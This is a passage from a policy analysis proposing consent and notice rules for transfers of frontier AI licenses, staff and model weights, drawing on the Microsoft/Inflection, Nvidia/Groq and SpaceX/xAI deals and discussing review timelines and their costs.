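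AI models and chatbots become obsolete quickly unless skilled people keep improving them, so the development team was the core of Inflection's business. By hiring that team together, Microsoft gained the team's collective know-how and could continue Inflection's work on consumer AI. The CMA considered this enough to count as acquiring an enterprise, and the technology license strengthened its conclusion. The CMA still cleared the deal because Inflection had few users and put little competitive pressure on its rivals.

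Inflection also had to arrange for its former employees, now at Microsoft, to give its new staff technical support. This would be the most worrying part of the deal for a safety regulator, because Inflection would still have had its license and its models but needed another company's engineers to help run the models.

The British review came too late to stop the move. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) shows that the formal inquiry began on July 16, almost four months after Microsoft announced the hiring, and ended on September 4. A competition authority can sometimes repair the damage after a deal, for instance by ordering a sale, but a safety regulator can't take back the knowledge that engineers bring to their new employer.

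Nvidia made a similar deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder, its president and other staff, while Groq continued as a separate company under a new chief executive. Groq doesn't train frontier models, so it would not have needed a training license, but a lab could use the same structure. Vaithyanathan reports that the US Senate asked Nvidia for information about the agreement. She also notes that Brazil ordered a merger review of the Inflection deal because it was economically similar to an ordinary acquisition.

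### A consent and notice rule for AI

An AI law should require consent for changes that would be hard to reverse, and notice for the rest. The time limits below borrow from the bank and radio rules, and Congress could adjust them:

| Change | What the law would require | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another company becomes the license holder, including through a merger | Consent | 60 days, which the regulator can extend once by another 60 |
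| The license holder gets a new parent or controller | Consent | Same |
| The group adds a shell company above the license holder, with the same controllers | Consent on a short form | 10 working days |
| Licensed staff, weights or computing contracts move to another company in the group | Consent | 10 working days if the regulator has already vetted that company, otherwise 60 days |
| A full copy of the weights goes to an outside company | Consent, unless the license already allows it | 30 days |
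| The license holder sells rights to its technology to a company that is recruiting its team | Consent to the agreement | 30 days |
| An investor reaches 10% without becoming a controller | Notice from the investor | 30 days beforehand |
| A quarter of the training, safety and security staff leave within six months | Notice | 5 working days afterward |
| A controller dies or loses legal capacity | Notice, then an application | Notice at once, application within 30 days |

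If the regulator missed a deadline for approving a new controller, the purchase could go ahead, as in banking. A transfer of the license, the team or the weights would still have to wait for approval, though the group could ask a court to order the regulator to decide.

The short form would apply only if the new company had no business, employees or debts of its own. MidCo would normally qualify, but SpaceX would not, so its purchase of xAI would have needed a full review.

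The requirement for a departing team would not stop anyone from changing jobs. The regulator would review the agreement between the companies, and Inflection had several, including the technology license. The requirement should depend on job offers because, as Microsoft's point about individual choice shows, nobody knows at signing how many people will accept. It could apply once the buyer had made offers to a quarter of the training, safety and security staff within a year. Offers from the buyer's affiliates would count too, so that it could not avoid the requirement by dividing the recruiting among its subsidiaries.

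The regulator should rarely refuse such an agreement, because the researchers might leave anyway and a struggling lab would lose the money. Instead, the regulator could require ResearchCo either to keep enough security staff to guard the weights or to delete the weights under supervision. The rival would need its own license before the team could train a frontier model there.

Each application for consent should include:

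- a chart of the group before and after the change
- new answers to the six questions in the inventory, with supporting documents
- every contract in the deal, including side agreements
- the names of the staff who would move, and the location of every copy of the weights
- signed conditions from any new parent, and its letter of credit
- a plan for each training run under way.

A company should gain nothing by going ahead with a deal without consent. The license would not transfer, an unapproved investor could not vote its shares, and both parties would owe penalties.

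### Training runs under way

An application should not stop a run. ResearchCo would keep the license until the deal closed, and the run would continue with the same engineers, safeguards and limits. Holdco could not move the on-call staff or change who controls the machines in the meantime.

At closing, the new license holder would have to pause the training run as a drill. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, so a short pause should lose little work. If the new holder failed the drill, ResearchCo would keep control of the run until the new holder passed.

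If the group changed hands without consent, the regulator would order the training run to pause at the next checkpoint. It could let the run resume once it had confirmed who controlled the machines and the weights, even if the rest of the review took longer. After a founder's death, the run could continue for 30 days under the existing managers unless the regulator saw a particular danger.

### Is the delay worth it?

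ComputeCo pays $6.4 billion over 36 months for computing power, or about $5.8 million a day. If a review paused every run and left all of ComputeCo's machines idle for 60 days, Holdco would waste about $350 million. Letting the run continue under ResearchCo avoids most of that cost and delays only the deal.

That time can still matter. If SpaceX and xAI had applied on the day they signed, a 60-day review would have moved their closing from February 2 to April 1, well before SpaceX's shares began trading in June. A 180-day review would have lasted until July 30, and SpaceX might have had to postpone its share sale or go ahead without xAI.

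A lab that is running out of money can't always wait even 60 days. Its security staff might leave during the review, which would make the weights less safe. The regulator should therefore be able to approve emergency funding within a few days, on condition that the investor gets no control over the lab and no access to the weights until the full review is over.

There is no public evidence that the xAI mergers or the Inflection deal made any model more dangerous. The argument for requiring prior consent is that a group could otherwise easily undo the regulator's other decisions. Holdco could accept every condition, receive the license, and move ResearchCo's engineers to a company with no duties the next day. A 10-day wait for an internal move is a small burden compared with that risk. The 60-day wait is harder to justify for a buyer that the regulator already knows well, such as another license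 holder. In those cases, the regulator should try to finish much sooner.
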